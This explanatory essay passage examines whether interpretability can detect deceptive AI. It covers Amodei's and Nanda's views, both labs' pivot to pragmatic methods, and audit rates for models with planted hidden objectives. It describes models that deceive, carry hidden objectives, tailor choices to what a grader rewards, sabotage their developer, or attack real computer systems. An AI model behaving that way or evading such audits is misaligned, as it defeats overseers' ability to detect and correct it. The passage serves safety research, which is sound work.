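Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it is hard to rule out deception from a model's behaviour alone because nobody designs its inner workings. Amodei wrote that developers need something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and cited the audit of the planted objective as an early sign that it could help.

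Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes the same year by arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools miss a good deal, so when researchers find no sign of deception, they may have overlooked it. Nanda recommended combining imperfect methods, so that a problem would have to get past all of them to go unnoticed, and did not conclude that interpretability research is useless or that tests of behaviour are reliable.

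Nanda's team had meanwhile moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, towards problems whose solutions researchers can check on today's models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on the Sonnet 4.5 case, where adding or subtracting a direction worked better than more complex methods. By July 2026, the aims of this research included auditing models for misalignment and improving how developers monitor them, according to Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

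Anthropic's team has moved the same way. Lindsey writes that its main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year its priorities have shifted towards work that can improve safety now or within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Another is that after a series of incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That question concerns activity at one moment, so it is much narrower than what the model wants in general, and current methods can sometimes answer it.

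The two companies' changes of plan show that two of the groups with the best access to large models no longer expect a full reading of circuits soon enough to rely on it. They don't prove that such a reading is impossible.

### Weaker claims that the evidence supports

Researchers can sometimes detect that a model represents a plan, a suspicion or a belief about reward, and can show that perturbing this representation changes what the model does next. They can find some planted objectives, most easily when they have the training data or a good guess about what to look for. They can also measure whether a model's choices on a given kind of task depend on what it expects its grader to reward. Most of these results relied on activity, training data or behaviour, and none came from reading the weights alone.

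A positive finding is also stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit raises no false alarms and detects hidden objectives 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in Sheshadri and colleagues' table. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. The average success rate on the models that were hardest to audit was 22 per cent, and at that rate a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent. Real audits use better investigators and combine several methods, and Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Nobody knows how often they would catch a model that hides its aims well, because there is no collection of such models to test them on.
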